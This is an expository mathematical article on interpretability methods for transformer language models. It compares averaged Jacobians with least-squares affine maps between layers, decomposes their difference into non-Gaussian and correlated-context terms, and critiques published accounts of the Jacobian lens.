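# Averaged Jacobians and least-squares affine fits as summaries of the map between transformer layers

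## The map between two layers and two linear summaries of it

A transformer, the kind of neural network behind today's large language models, gives each token (a word or piece of a word) a vector and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, often several dozen, before it predicts the next token. The computation between one layer and a later one is long and nonlinear. Researchers who want to know what a vector from the middle of the stack will become at the top often replace that computation with a single matrix, and two such matrices are in use. The averaged Jacobian is the derivative of the later vector with respect to the earlier one, averaged over many texts. The least-squares affine map is an ordinary regression of the later vector on the earlier one. The two matrices have the same shape and similar uses, so they are easy to confuse, but they generally differ, and a claim that holds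 for one may fail for the other.

### What a transformer carries from layer to layer

At every token position the model keeps one vector, the *residual stream*. Its length $d$ varies: 4,096 numbers in the Llama and OLMo models that *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (2026) covers, 2,560 in the Gemma model. A layer does not overwrite this vector. It computes an update and adds it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, write the standard layer as two additions:

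$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell).$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the set of vectors at all positions after layer $\ell$. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) acts on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each entry, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. Only attention lets one position affect another. In a model that generates text, attention computes a set of weights for each position over that position and the ones before it, then adds in a weighted sum of linearly transformed vectors from those positions. After the last layer, the model rescales the vector (normalisation) and multiplies it by the *unembedding* matrix $W_U$ to get one score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities.

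Now pick one vector $h$, at one position and one layer, and a vector $y$ at a later layer, either at the same position or further on in the text. What $y$ turns out to be depends on $h$ and on whatever else feeds into it, chiefly the residual streams at the other positions. Call all of that the *context*, $c$, and write

$$y = F(h, c).$$

$F$ is not linear in $h$. The MLPs contain nonlinear functions, and each layer also normalises its input by dividing a vector by its size, a step the two equations above leave out. Attention is also nonlinear because its weights come from products of the vectors with one another, so $h$ affects both what attention moves and how much of it. If the weights were held fixed, attention would be a linear operation, as Elhage and colleagues noted in 2021.

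$F$ also differs from one context to the next. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (Ostrow, Qian and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a text announcing that today is opposite day. The model then has to process everything that follows according to that rule, so $F$ should map the same vector at the same layer to a different output than it would without the announcement.

A matrix can reproduce a model's prediction almost exactly if it only has to work for one input. Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, changed how the gradient is computed to obtain such matrices for Llama 3, Gemma 3, Qwen 3 and several other model families, with models of up to 70 billion parameters. But each new input needs a new matrix. It is hard to find one matrix that works for all inputs, and any such matrix is a compromise.

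### The derivative in one context, and its average

Suppose the residual stream had only two entries and the context were a single number, with

$$y_1 = h_1 + c\,h_2, \qquad y_2 = h_2 + h_1^2.$$

At $h = (1, 2)$ and $c = 3$ this gives $y = (7, 3)$. The *local Jacobian* is the table of first derivatives of each entry of $y$ with respect to each entry of $h$, at that point and in that context:

$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial h} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & c \\ 2h_1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 3 \\ 2 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

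The left-hand column describes how $y$ responds to a small change in $h_1$. If $h_1$ increases by 0.1, the matrix predicts that $y$ will change by $(0.1, 0.2)$, and the actual change is $(0.1, 0.21)$. If $h_1$ increases by 1, the predicted change is $(1, 2)$, but the actual change is $(1, 3)$. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) describes how, in general, the approximation becomes exact as the change in the input approaches zero, and is usable over a smaller range where the function curves more.

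The 1s on the diagonal come from the toy model adding its update to its input, as a real layer does. For a single layer, the Jacobian is the identity matrix plus the derivative of the update. In a real model the matrix is $d \times d$, which for $d = 4{,}096$ means nearly 17 million entries. "In one context" means that the residual streams at the other positions are held fixed at the source layer. Above that layer, the later positions can change because attention carries the nudge to them.

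When the context changes from $c = 3$ to $c = -1$, the top right entry falls from 3 to −1, so a small increase in $h_2$ now lowers $y_1$ instead of raising it. The average of the two matrices has a 1 in that position, a response that occurs in neither context. Ostrow and colleagues make this objection to averaged Jacobians in general, arguing that the average need not behave like any of the matrices that went into it. They illustrate this on four open language models by comparing the singular values (the factors by which a matrix stretches space in different directions) of individual Jacobians with those of the mean.

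Why average at all, then? Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, answer that a Jacobian from a single prompt mixes two things, the model's general disposition to put a concept into words and the particular use that this prompt makes of the concept. Averaging over many prompts is meant to keep the general part. The *averaged Jacobian* is

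$$J = \mathbb{E}_{(h,c)}\!\left[\frac{\partial F}{\partial h}(h, c)\right],$$

where the expectation runs over pairs of vector and context as they occur together in real text.

*Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* also reports mean Jacobians, each over 1,000 samples, but they do not meet that last condition. They are computed for one layer at a time, with each vector passed alone through an isolated copy of the layer, so attention has no other positions to draw on. These are valid averages over $h$, but they leave out the context and so are not the $J$ of the formula.

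### A line through three points

In one dimension, least-squares regression picks the line with the smallest sum of squared vertical errors. Its slope is the covariance of $y$ and $h$ divided by the variance of $h$. For the three observations $(h, y) = (0, 1)$, $(1, 2)$ and $(2, 6)$, the means are 1 and 3. The products of the deviations sum to 5 and the squared deviations of $h$ sum to 2, so the slope is $5/2 = 2.5$ and the constant is $3 - 2.5 = 0.5$. The line predicts 0.5, 3 and 5.5, and its squared errors sum to 1.5.

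With vectors the recipe is the same, except that a matrix takes the place of the slope. The *least-squares affine map* is

$$(W, b) = \arg\min_{W,\,b}\ \mathbb{E}\,\lVert y - (Wh + b)\rVert^2,$$

with the solution $W = \mathrm{Cov}(y, h)\,\mathrm{Cov}(h)^{-1}$ and $b = \mathbb{E}[y] - W\,\mathbb{E}[h]$. ("Affine" means a matrix followed by the addition of a constant.) It requires no derivative, and Yan and colleagues point out that $F$ need not even have one.

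The context $c$ does not appear in that formula. Suppose the three observations came from the rule $y = h + c$, with $c$ equal to 1, 1 and 4. The derivative of $y$ with respect to $h$ is then 1 for every $h$ and $c$, so $J = 1$, but the regression slope is still 2.5. Both numbers are correct, and they differ because $c$ happened to be large where $h$ was large. This makes $h$ a predictor of $c$, so the slope also includes the increase in $y$ that came from $c$.

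If we only observe that $h$ is 1 rather than 0, we should expect $y$ to be 2.5 higher. But if we change $h$ from 0 to 1 in the first observation and hold $c$ fixed, $y$ rises from 1 to 2. The best line with slope 1 has a sum of squared errors of 6, compared with 1.5 for the line with slope 2.5. However, the slope of 2.5 overestimates the effect of changing $h$ by 1.5.

$J$ describes how the later state would move, on average, if someone nudged this vector and left everything else at that layer unchanged. $W$ and $b$ are used together to predict the later state from the observed vector. That prediction can reflect anything that tends to accompany the vector, which in a transformer is a great deal, because the neighbouring residual streams come from the same passage of text.

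As Yan and colleagues explain, the two matrices are equal in the special case where the activations follow a normal distribution and $y$ depends on $h$ alone. Even then, $(W, b)$ maps a state to a state, while $J$ maps a change in $h$ to a change in $y$ and has no constant term.

### From the logit lens to the Jacobian lens

The oldest method in this family has no matrix to estimate. A *lens*, in this literature, is a method that turns an intermediate state into a ranked list of tokens, and the *logit lens* of 2020 does so by treating the intermediate state as if it were already the last one:

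$$\mathrm{lens}(h) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(h)\big).$$

The logit lens assumes that $F(h, c) = h$. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues describe this in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) as setting the updates of all later layers to zero. The method works reasonably well for GPT-2 (OpenAI, 2019). For BLOOM and OPT 125M, both released in 2022, they found that the top token in more than half of the layers was often the input token.

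This method is not guaranteed to work. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) explains that the residual stream has no built-in coordinate system. A layer may store a concept along any direction that suits later computation, and only the last layers have to line up with the unembedding. Gurnee and colleagues, who propose a replacement, still call the method quite useful in practice, though less reliable in early layers.

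In 2023 two groups replaced the identity map in the logit lens with a learned map. Yom Din, Karidi and colleagues (2023), in *Jump to Conclusions*, ran sentences through GPT-2 and BERT (an older Google model that fills in missing words), recorded the states at pairs of layers, and used linear regression to fit a matrix from the earlier state to the later one, without the constant $b$. The *tuned lens* of Belrose and colleagues has both a matrix and a constant for each layer, because the updates that the logit lens sets to zero need not be zero on average. But it is trained to match the final token probabilities, not the final state, so it is an affine map but not the least-squares one. Both papers are dated as evidence about current models (the larger of the two studies stopped at 20 billion parameters), but their constructions are still the ones to know.

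Averaging Jacobians also has a past. Hernandez and colleagues had used the mean Jacobian over a handful of examples to build maps for single relations, such as the one that leads from "Miles Davis" to "trumpet". The *Jacobian lens*, or J-lens, which Gurnee and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic published in July 2026, applies the idea to the model's output as a whole:

$$\mathrm{lens}(h) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J h)\big),$$

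with $y$ a residual stream at or near the end of the stack. Setting $J$ to the identity gives back the logit lens. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) locates the difference from the tuned lens in where the matrix comes from. It is the model's own local linearisation, and nobody fits it to a decoding target.

$J$ describes small changes, but the formula for the J-lens multiplies it by the whole state $h$, as if $h$ were a small change from zero. Calculus doesn't justify this step. As Ostrow and colleagues point out, the argument from derivatives holds only near the point where they are taken. The definition alone therefore cannot show that the J-lens reads a state correctly, and experiments are needed to test it.

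### What people use the maps for

These maps are mostly of interest as a way to read a model's internal states. One applies a map and then the unembedding to a state, and the top-ranked tokens may show what the model is working with before it produces any output. The same method works on directions. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) uses the J-lens to characterise what a direction in the residual stream disposes a model to say, ranking the vocabulary by how well each token's lens vector aligns with that direction. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* applies lenses to the difference between models to look for backdoors, which are behaviours that stay hidden until a trigger sets them off.

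A map from an early layer to a late one can also replace the layers between them, which saves computation. Yom Din and colleagues tried this with early exit, in which the model stops computing once an intermediate prediction looks good enough. At 95% accuracy, their regression saved a further 7.9% of GPT-2's layers and 5.4% of BERT's, beyond what the untransformed states allowed. Regression is the natural choice for this purpose because the map only has to predict the later state, whatever makes that state predictable.

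Researchers often steer a model towards or away from a concept by adding a vector $v$, scaled by some strength $\alpha$, to the residual stream. A linear map can predict the effect without running the remaining layers. The later state should move by about $\alpha J v$ using the averaged Jacobian, or $\alpha W v$ using the regression. Small pushes favour $J$, because derivatives describe the effect of small changes. But the pushes used in practice are not always small, and in the two-entry example above, a push of one unit made the derivative's prediction wrong by a third.

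## What each summary estimates, and when they are equal

The two predictions for a steering push, $\alpha J v$ and $\alpha W v$, agree for every direction $v$ only if $W = J$. Under fairly mild smoothness assumptions, the difference $W - J$ is the sum of two terms. The *non-Gaussian term* arises when the activations are not normally distributed and the map is curved. The *correlated-context term* arises when the context varies with the source vector. Collecting more text does not shrink either term, because neither is sampling noise.

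Both terms come from comparing $W$ and $J$ with a third object, the average later state for a given source vector:

$$m(h) = \mathbb{E}[\,y \mid h\,].$$

The same $h$ can occur with many contexts $c$, and $m(h)$ is the average of $F(h, c)$ over them, weighted by how often each occurs with that $h$. The difference between $W$ and the average slope of $m$ is the non-Gaussian term, and the difference between that average slope and $J$ is the correlated-context term.

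### What the regression approximates

Whatever $W$ is, the least-squares constant $b$ makes the average error zero. Write $\tilde h$ and $\tilde y$ for the deviations of $h$ and $y$ from their means, and $\Sigma$ for $\mathrm{Cov}(h)$. What remains is to minimise $\mathbb{E}\lVert \tilde y - W\tilde h\rVert^2$. Setting the derivative with respect to every entry of $W$ to zero gives

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\tilde y - W\tilde h)\,\tilde h^\top\big] = 0, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad W\,\Sigma = \mathrm{Cov}(y, h).$$

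These *normal equations* require the leftover error to be uncorrelated with every entry of $h$. If $\Sigma$ has an inverse, their only solution is $W = \mathrm{Cov}(y,h)\,\Sigma^{-1}$.

To see where $m$ comes in, split the error in two:

$$\mathbb{E}\lVert y - (Wh + b)\rVert^2 = \mathbb{E}\lVert y - m(h)\rVert^2 + \mathbb{E}\lVert m(h) - (Wh + b)\rVert^2.$$

The cross term vanishes because $y - m(h)$ averages to zero at every value of $h$. The first term on the right is the spread of $y$ among contexts that share the same $h$, and no function of $h$ can remove it. Only the second term depends on $W$ and $b$. So the regression finds the best affine approximation to $m$, and two models with the same $m$ get the same $W$ even if their $F$ differs.

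### An average slope written as a covariance

$W$ is built from covariances and $J$ from derivatives, so comparing them requires a way to turn one into the other. Integration by parts does this. Let $p(h)$ be the density of the activations and let

$$s(h) = \nabla \log p(h) = \frac{\nabla p(h)}{p(h)}$$

be its *score function*, which points in the direction in which activations become more common. In one dimension,

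$$\mathbb{E}[m'(h)] = \int m'(h)\,p(h)\,dh = \big[m(h)\,p(h)\big]_{-\infty}^{\infty} - \int m(h)\,p'(h)\,dh = -\,\mathbb{E}[m(h)\,s(h)].$$

The last step uses $p' = p\,s$ and assumes that $m(h)\,p(h)$ goes to zero at both ends. Doing the same for each output and each input coordinate gives the matrix version, the *score identity*:

$$\mathbb{E}[\nabla m(h)] = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[m(h)\,s(h)^\top\big].$$

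Stoker (1986), in *Consistent Estimation of Scaled Coefficients*, used the identity to connect derivatives with covariances in econometrics, where researchers can observe people's behavior but cannot differentiate the function that produces it. The score depends only on the distribution of the explanatory variables, so researchers can estimate the function's average slope without knowing its form.

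Stoker also gives an intuition for it. Suppose every $h$ moves by the same small amount $\theta$. We can compute the new average of $m$ by averaging $m(h + \theta)$ over the old density $p(h)$, or by averaging $m(h)$ over the shifted density $p(h - \theta)$. The two results must agree for every $\theta$, so their derivatives at $\theta = 0$ agree too. Differentiating the first average gives the average slope of $m$, and differentiating the second gives minus the average of $m$ times the score.

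### Normal activations

If $h$ follows a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, its log density is a constant minus $\tfrac12 (h-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu)$. The score is then a linear function of the deviation from the mean, $s(h) = -\Sigma^{-1}(h - \mu)$. Put this into the score identity:

$$\mathbb{E}[\nabla m(h)] = \mathbb{E}\big[m(h)\,(h-\mu)^\top\big]\,\Sigma^{-1} = \mathrm{Cov}(m(h), h)\,\Sigma^{-1} = W.$$

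The last equality holds because $m(h)$ and $y$ have the same covariance with $h$. So for normal activations the regression matrix equals the average slope of $m$, however curved $m$ is. Charles Stein published this identity in 1981. A related result is that when the outcome depends on $h$ only through a single weighted sum of its entries, least squares on normal data recovers the weights up to a common factor. *Scalable Approximations for Generalized Linear Problems* credits the general form of that result to David Brillinger in the early 1980s, and the special case of logistic regression to Ronald Fisher in the 1930s.

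The two slopes can be equal and still describe $m$ poorly. Take $y = h^3$ with $h$ normal, mean 0 and variance 1. The average slope and $W$ are both 3, but $y$ has variance 15 and the line accounts for only 9 of it. With $y = h^2$, both slopes are zero, although $h$ determines $y$ completely. Zhang (2025), in *A sensitivity analysis for the average derivative effect*, warns that positive and negative derivatives can cancel, as they do here, and the average then hides an effect that exists at almost every point.

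### The non-Gaussian term

The normal distribution is the only one that works for every $m$. If a score is linear in $h$, integrating it gives a quadratic log density, and a quadratic log density is a normal distribution. For any other distribution there is something left over. Call it $r$:

$$s(h) = -\Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu) + r(h).$$

With $\tilde m$ for $m$ minus its mean, the score identity becomes

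$$W - \mathbb{E}[\nabla m(h)] = \mathbb{E}\big[\tilde m(h)\,r(h)^\top\big].$$

This is the non-Gaussian term. Yan and colleagues derive it in this form for the Jacobian lens, and Stoker has the same expression with the opposite sign. He adds a refinement. Since $r$ is itself what remains after regressing the score on $h$, it is uncorrelated with $h$. Subtracting $Wh + b$ from $m$ therefore changes nothing, and the term equals

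$$\mathbb{E}\big[(m(h) - Wh - b)\,r(h)^\top\big].$$

Only the part of $m$ that an affine fit misses can contribute to the term. The term is therefore zero for any distribution of $h$ if $m$ is affine, and it is also zero for any $m$ if $h$ is normal. Otherwise, it can still be zero if the curvature of $m$ and the departure of $h$ from normality happen to be uncorrelated.

A cubic function illustrates how much the two summaries can differ. Let $y = h^3$, with no context, where $h$ has mean 0 and variance 1. The average slope is $3\,\mathbb{E}[h^2] = 3$ for every such distribution, but the regression slope is $\mathbb{E}[h^4]$, which depends on how heavy the tails are.

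| Distribution of $h$ | Average slope | $W$ |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 3 | 1.8 |
| Normal | 3 | 3 |
| Laplace | 3 | 6 |

The Laplace distribution has a sharp peak and tails that fall off exponentially, more slowly than the normal's. Its score is $-\sqrt2$ for positive $h$ and $+\sqrt2$ for negative $h$, so $r(h) = h - \sqrt2\,\mathrm{sign}(h)$. The mean of $h^3 r(h)$ is $6 - 3 = 3$, which is exactly the gap in the table.

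The score identity fails for the uniform distribution because the density jumps to zero at $\pm\sqrt3$, where $h^3$ is not zero, so the boundary term in the integration by parts does not vanish. The score is zero inside the interval, so the identity would give an average slope of 0 instead of 3. The table is still correct because its values depend only on the definitions of the two slopes, but the formula for the non-Gaussian term does not apply unless one first smooths the edges of the distribution.

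Why do the tails matter so much? A regression slope in one dimension is itself an average of derivatives, with its own weights:

$$W = \int m'(t)\,\omega(t)\,dt, \qquad \omega(t) = \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\int_t^\infty (u - \mu)\,p(u)\,du,$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of $h$. *Semiparametrically efficient estimation of the average linear regression function* (2018) discusses this kind of representation, which it takes from earlier work by Angrist and Krueger. The ordinary average slope weights each point by its density $p(t)$, and for a normal distribution $\omega$ and $p$ are identical. For the uniform distribution, $\omega$ is 1.5 times the density at the centre and falls to zero at the edges, so the regression mostly reflects the flat middle of the cube. For the Laplace distribution it is half the density at the centre and exceeds it beyond about 0.71, which favours the steep ends.

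With the same Laplace distribution, a function that flattens out makes the regression slope $W$ smaller than the average slope. If $y = h$ between $-1$ and $1$ and stays constant beyond that range, the average slope is about 0.76 and $W$ is about 0.58. Heavy tails can therefore make $W$ larger or smaller than the average slope, depending on how the function behaves there.

### Context that varies with the source vector

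So far the comparison has been between $W$ and the average slope of $m$. Backpropagation through a transformer instead computes the slope of $F$ with the context held fixed, whereas in real text the context usually changes when $h$ does.

Write the conditional mean out as an average over contexts, $m(h) = \int F(h,c)\,p(c \mid h)\,dc$. Here $h$ appears twice, so the product rule gives two terms:

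$$\nabla m(h) = \int \frac{\partial F}{\partial h}(h,c)\,p(c \mid h)\,dc + \int F(h,c)\,\big(\partial_h\,p(c \mid h)\big)^\top dc.$$

The first is the response to $h$ in each context. The second is the change in which contexts one finds with $h$. Averaging over $h$ turns the first into $J$, and after writing $\partial_h p = p\,\partial_h \log p$ in the second,

$$\mathbb{E}[\nabla m(h)] = J + \mathbb{E}\big[F(h,c)\,\partial_h \log p(c \mid h)^\top\big].$$

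Adding the non-Gaussian term gives the full difference between the two summaries:

$$W - J = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\tilde m(h)\,r(h)^\top\big]}_{\text{non-Gaussian}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[F(h,c)\,\partial_h \log p(c \mid h)^\top\big]}_{\text{correlated context}}.$$

The second term is familiar in economics. In *Nonparametric Identification in Panels using Quantiles*, Chernozhukov, Fernandez-Val and colleagues (2013) derive it with the same product rule and call it an analogue of "heterogeneity bias", a term they trace to Chamberlain (1982). Their application is household spending. Families that spend more in total may also have different tastes, so comparing them with thriftier families does not show what one family would buy if its budget grew. Because the economists can't observe tastes, they remove the bias indirectly, by comparing how each household's purchases change between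 two years and focusing on households whose total spending stayed the same. A researcher with access to a model's weights doesn't need this indirect method, because the context is recorded and backpropagation gives the derivative with the context fixed.

A linear example isolates the term. Let

$$y = 0.5\,h + c,$$

where $h$ and $c$ are normal with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation 0.8. The derivative with respect to $h$ is 0.5 in every context, so $J = 0.5$. The regression slope is $\mathrm{Cov}(y,h) = 0.5 + 0.8 = 1.3$. Everything here is normal and linear, so the non-Gaussian term is zero and the whole gap of 0.8 comes from the context. As with the three observations earlier, the regression slope predicts better, with a mean squared error of 0.36 against 1, but it overstates the effect of changing $h$ alone, here by a factor of 2.6.

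$W$ can also have the opposite sign from $J$. With $y = 0.5\,h - c$ and the same correlation, $J$ is still 0.5 but $W$ is $-0.3$.

This is *omitted-variable bias*, which can arise when a regression leaves out a relevant variable. When $h$ and $c$ are jointly normal, the correlated-context term has the textbook form $K B$, where $K$ is the average derivative of $y$ with respect to the context and $B = \mathrm{Cov}(c,h)\,\Sigma^{-1}$ is the slope from regressing the context on $h$. In the example, $K = 1$ and $B = 0.8$. The correlated-context term is a bias only if the goal is to estimate the effect of changing $h$.

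One can reach the same term through the score. Zhang writes the average derivative with confounders held fixed as minus the expected product of the outcome and a conditional score. In the present notation that is $J = -\mathbb{E}[y\,s(h \mid c)^\top]$, where $s(h \mid c)$ is the score of $h$ among cases with the same context. At any given $h$, the conditional scores average to the ordinary score $s(h)$. Subtracting the two identities then gives

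$$\mathbb{E}[\nabla m(h)] - J = \mathbb{E}\big[(y - m(h))\,(s(h \mid c) - s(h))^\top\big].$$

The term is therefore nonzero only if contexts differ in their effect on $y$ at the same $h$ and those same contexts become more or less common as $h$ changes. The first factor is zero if $y$ depends on $h$ alone, and the second is zero if $c$ is independent of $h$.

The two terms of $W - J$ can also cancel. Let $h$ be uniform with mean 0 and variance 1, let $c$ equal $0.8\,h$ plus independent noise, and let $y = h^3 + 1.5\,c$. The curvature puts the regression slope 1.2 below the average derivative, and the context raises it by 1.2, so $W$ and $J$ are both 3. If $W$ and $J$ were equal on a real model, that would not prove that its activations are normal or that its context does not matter.

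### A theory of the Jacobian lens as a regression

In August 2026, Yan and colleagues used Stein's result to explain why the Jacobian lens works. The averaged Jacobian equals the least-squares map when activations are normally distributed, so they argue that the lens approximates the optimal linear readout of future states, and that the approximation improves as activations get closer to normal.

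They take $y$ to be the average of the final-layer states at the current and all later positions, as the Jacobian lens does, and write it as a function $f(h)$ of the state at one position. This omits the context, because the later layers also read the states at other positions. Taking $f$ to be the conditional mean $m$ would repair this, and every step up to Stein's result would then hold. But the derivative in that result would be the slope of $m$, which is not the matrix that backpropagation returns.

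The difference is clear in the limiting case where the source layer is the final layer and the target is the average of the final states at $n$ positions, starting with the current one. No computation remains, so changing the current state has no effect on the final states at the other positions, and $J$ is the identity matrix divided by $n$. A regression can still find that the current state predicts the later ones, since they come from the same passage. The correlated-context term then supplies all of the prediction about later positions, and the theory does not account for it.

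In the same paper, Yan and colleagues compare a theoretical error for the lens with the measured error at each layer of Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba. The errors due to nonlinearity and non-normality both fall as the source layer approaches the target, and Yan and colleagues conclude that the measurements support the theory. They also offer this trend as an explanation of why the lens reads early layers poorly.

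The trend is weak evidence for the theory. Fewer remaining layers leave less room for nonlinearity, so almost any account of the lens would predict that a linear approximation improves. The check also does not separate non-normality from context. Attributing all of a directly measured $W - J$ to $r(h)$ would wrongly include any correlated-context term.

There is a problem with the arithmetic too. The overall error in the paper is the sum of two squares. One is the mean squared error that remains after the best affine fit. The other is the squared size of the matrix $W - J$, that is, the sum of its squared entries. The first is in squared units of $y$ and the second in squared units of $y$ per unit of $h$, so the sum changes with the scale of the activations. The correct total follows from the normal equations. If one predicts $y$ with the matrix $J$ and the best constant for it, the mean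 squared error is

$$\mathbb{E}\lVert \tilde y - J\tilde h\rVert^2 = \mathbb{E}\lVert \tilde y - W\tilde h\rVert^2 + \mathrm{tr}\big[(W - J)\,\Sigma\,(W - J)^\top\big].$$

The covariance $\Sigma$ in the second term weights each direction by how much the activations vary along it. The published formula matches this one when $\Sigma$ is the identity matrix. In the Laplace example the variance is 1, so both formulas give a penalty of 9 for using a slope of 3 instead of 6. If $h$ is measured in units ten times as large, its variance becomes 0.01 and the slopes become 30 and 60. The squared difference between the slopes is then 900, but the predictions don't change, and the penalty weighted by the variance is still 9.

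The derivation remains valid for the case it covers. If $y$ depended on $h$ alone, the two summaries would be equal under normality, and without normality they would differ by exactly the derived remainder.

### How far activations are from normal

Ostrow and colleagues (October 2026) object to the normality assumption because transformer hidden states have heavy tails, outlier features, and a few activations that are orders of magnitude larger than the rest. They therefore consider the Gaussian form of Stein's lemma the wrong tool, and propose instead to explain the lens by how perturbations grow across layers.

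Their description of the activations rests on earlier measurements by other groups. In the table above, moving from a normal to a Laplace distribution doubled the regression slope, and that is a mild change compared with outliers of that size. The objection counts against the claim that $J$ is close to the optimal linear readout, but not against the score identity, which holds for any smooth density. Yan and colleagues say that strong departures from normality introduce a systematic gap. The size of that gap on trained models is an open question.

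Heavy tails alone do not settle that. Yan and colleagues give an upper bound on the non-Gaussian term, the product of the typical size of $\tilde m$ and the typical size of $r$. Stoker's refinement tightens it, because $\tilde m$ can give way to the part of $m$ that the affine fit misses:

$$\big\lVert \mathbb{E}[\tilde m\,r^\top] \big\rVert \;\le\; \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\lVert m(h) - Wh - b\rVert^2}\;\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\lVert r(h)\rVert^2}.$$

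If an affine map reproduces $m$ almost perfectly between two nearby layers, the term can be large only if $r$ is very large. Between distant layers, the affine fit is worse and the bound is weaker.

Heavy tails also distort the regression coefficients less when an output coordinate depends on $h$ only through a single weighted sum of its entries and the distribution of $h$ is *elliptical*, meaning that its density is constant on ellipsoids around the mean. The normal distribution is one example, but elliptical distributions can have tails of any weight. Stoker shows that under these conditions the regression coefficients are still proportional to the average derivatives, so the tails change the length of that row of $W$ but not its direction. Real activations probably do not meet these conditions. Outliers confined to particular features would not fit an ellipsoid, and a transformer's later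 state is unlikely to depend on only one weighted sum.

### The constant that the Jacobian lens leaves out

Even with $J = W$, the two methods as people use them give different predictions, because the Jacobian lens has no constant. The averaged Jacobian predicts that if $h$ moves away from its mean by $\tilde h$, then $y$ moves away from its own mean by about $J\tilde h$. To turn this into a prediction of the whole state, one has to add the means back:

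$$\hat y = \mathbb{E}[y] + J\,(h - \mathbb{E}[h]) = J h + b_J, \qquad b_J = \mathbb{E}[y] - J\,\mathbb{E}[h].$$

This constant minimizes the squared error when the matrix is fixed at $J$. The regression's constant follows the same rule, with $W$ in place of $J$.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes the lens as equivalent to replacing all the later layers with the matrix $J$, but this replacement omits the constant $b_J$. Suppose the later layers computed exactly $y = 10 + 2h$, and $h$ had a mean of 3. The derivative is 2 everywhere, with no curvature or dependence on context, yet at the mean state $Jh$ is 6 and the true value is 16. In general, omitting the constant adds $\lVert b_J\rVert^2$ to the mean squared error.

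Including $b_J$ would raise or lower each token's score before normalisation by a fixed amount, the same for every state at that layer. This can change the ranking of tokens, and those that the model favours in most contexts would presumably gain. Normalisation then divides the whole vector by one number, which doesn't affect the ranking. A prediction of the final output should include the constant, but it may be better to leave it out when measuring what a particular state contributes. The natural quantity for that purpose is $J(h - \mathbb{E}[h])$, the predicted departure from the average. The published formula uses $Jh$, which differs from both $Jh + b_J$ and $J(h - \mathbb{E}[h])$ by a fixed vector.

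### Text is discrete

The derivations above assume that activations have a smooth density, but a model has a finite vocabulary and a maximum text length, so the residual stream at a given layer can take only finitely many values. At the first layer, according to *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the residual stream encodes little more than the identity of the current token, so the activations there cluster around roughly as many points as the vocabulary has entries. The formulas hold if the points are blurred into a density. $W$ and $J$ need no density, because $W$ is a ratio of covariances and $J$ is an average of gradients, and both exist for any finite set of texts.

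*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) gives an example with two points. Let $h$ be $-1$ or $1$ with equal probability, and let $y = h^3$. The regression slope $W$ is 1, but the derivative is 3 at both points, so $J$ is 3. If instead $y = h$, the data and $W$ are the same, but $J$ is 1. $J$ depends on how the function behaves between and beyond the observed values, which does not affect $W$.

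Discreteness also makes the two terms of $W - J$ hard to measure as written. In a finite corpus most source vectors occur once, with one context, so there is no set of contexts with the same $h$ to average over, and $p(c \mid h)$ has to come from a model of the data. Guo and colleagues avoid the problem with a split that uses only means, covariances and gradients. Translated to the present setting, it is

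$$W - J = K B + S,$$

where $K$ and $B$ are the average derivative with respect to the context and the slope of the context on $h$, as in the omitted-variable formula. $S$, which they call the Stein residual, is the rest. It vanishes if $F$ is affine in $h$ and $c$ together, or if the two are jointly normal. For jointly normal data this split and the earlier one agree. Otherwise they can divide the same total differently, so a figure for "the context part" means little unless one says which split it comes from.

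Guo and colleagues also measured the Stein residual and the omitted-variable term in language models, for a narrower regression. It used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites activations as combinations of a few learned features. In GPT-2, two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B, they regressed the log-probability of the correct answer on the strength of one such feature at the last position. They compared the slope with the average gradient along the feature's direction. In the median, the gradient was between 2.8% and 4.6% of the slope, depending on the model. The median Stein residual was 58% to 92% as large as the slope, and the median omitted-variable term was 41% to 59% as large.

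These figures show that a regression slope and a gradient can differ by a factor of twenty or more inside a trained model, but they do not apply directly to $W$ and $J$ as defined here. A regression on one feature omits the rest of the residual-stream vector and the other positions, whereas $W$ uses the full vector. Each group in the evaluation also had at most eleven prompts, so the Stein residual is close to a comparison between a line through a few points and the gradients at those points.

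The small groups illustrate a more general limit. The differences between $n$ activation vectors span at most $n - 1$ dimensions, so eleven prompts cover at most ten of the thousands or more dimensions of the activation space. Adding to $F$ a linear function that is zero along those ten dimensions leaves all observed outputs unchanged, along with every statistic computed from the observed states and outputs, but it changes the average gradient by the gradient of the added function. Guo and colleagues prove this in general and report that in their data nearly all of the typical steering vector's length lay outside the observed span.

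With millions of tokens, the data span a much larger subspace, which may well be the whole space. Even that is not enough to determine $J$, because in the two-point example the data span the only dimension available and still do not determine the derivative. Computing $J$ requires differentiating the network itself, and the result includes the network's response to displacements that no text produces. That response matters for steering, because adding a steering vector can put the model in a state that no text produces. If the goal is to describe how states change from one ordinary text to another, though, $J$ may give weight to directions in which those states never move.

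## Computing an averaged Jacobian

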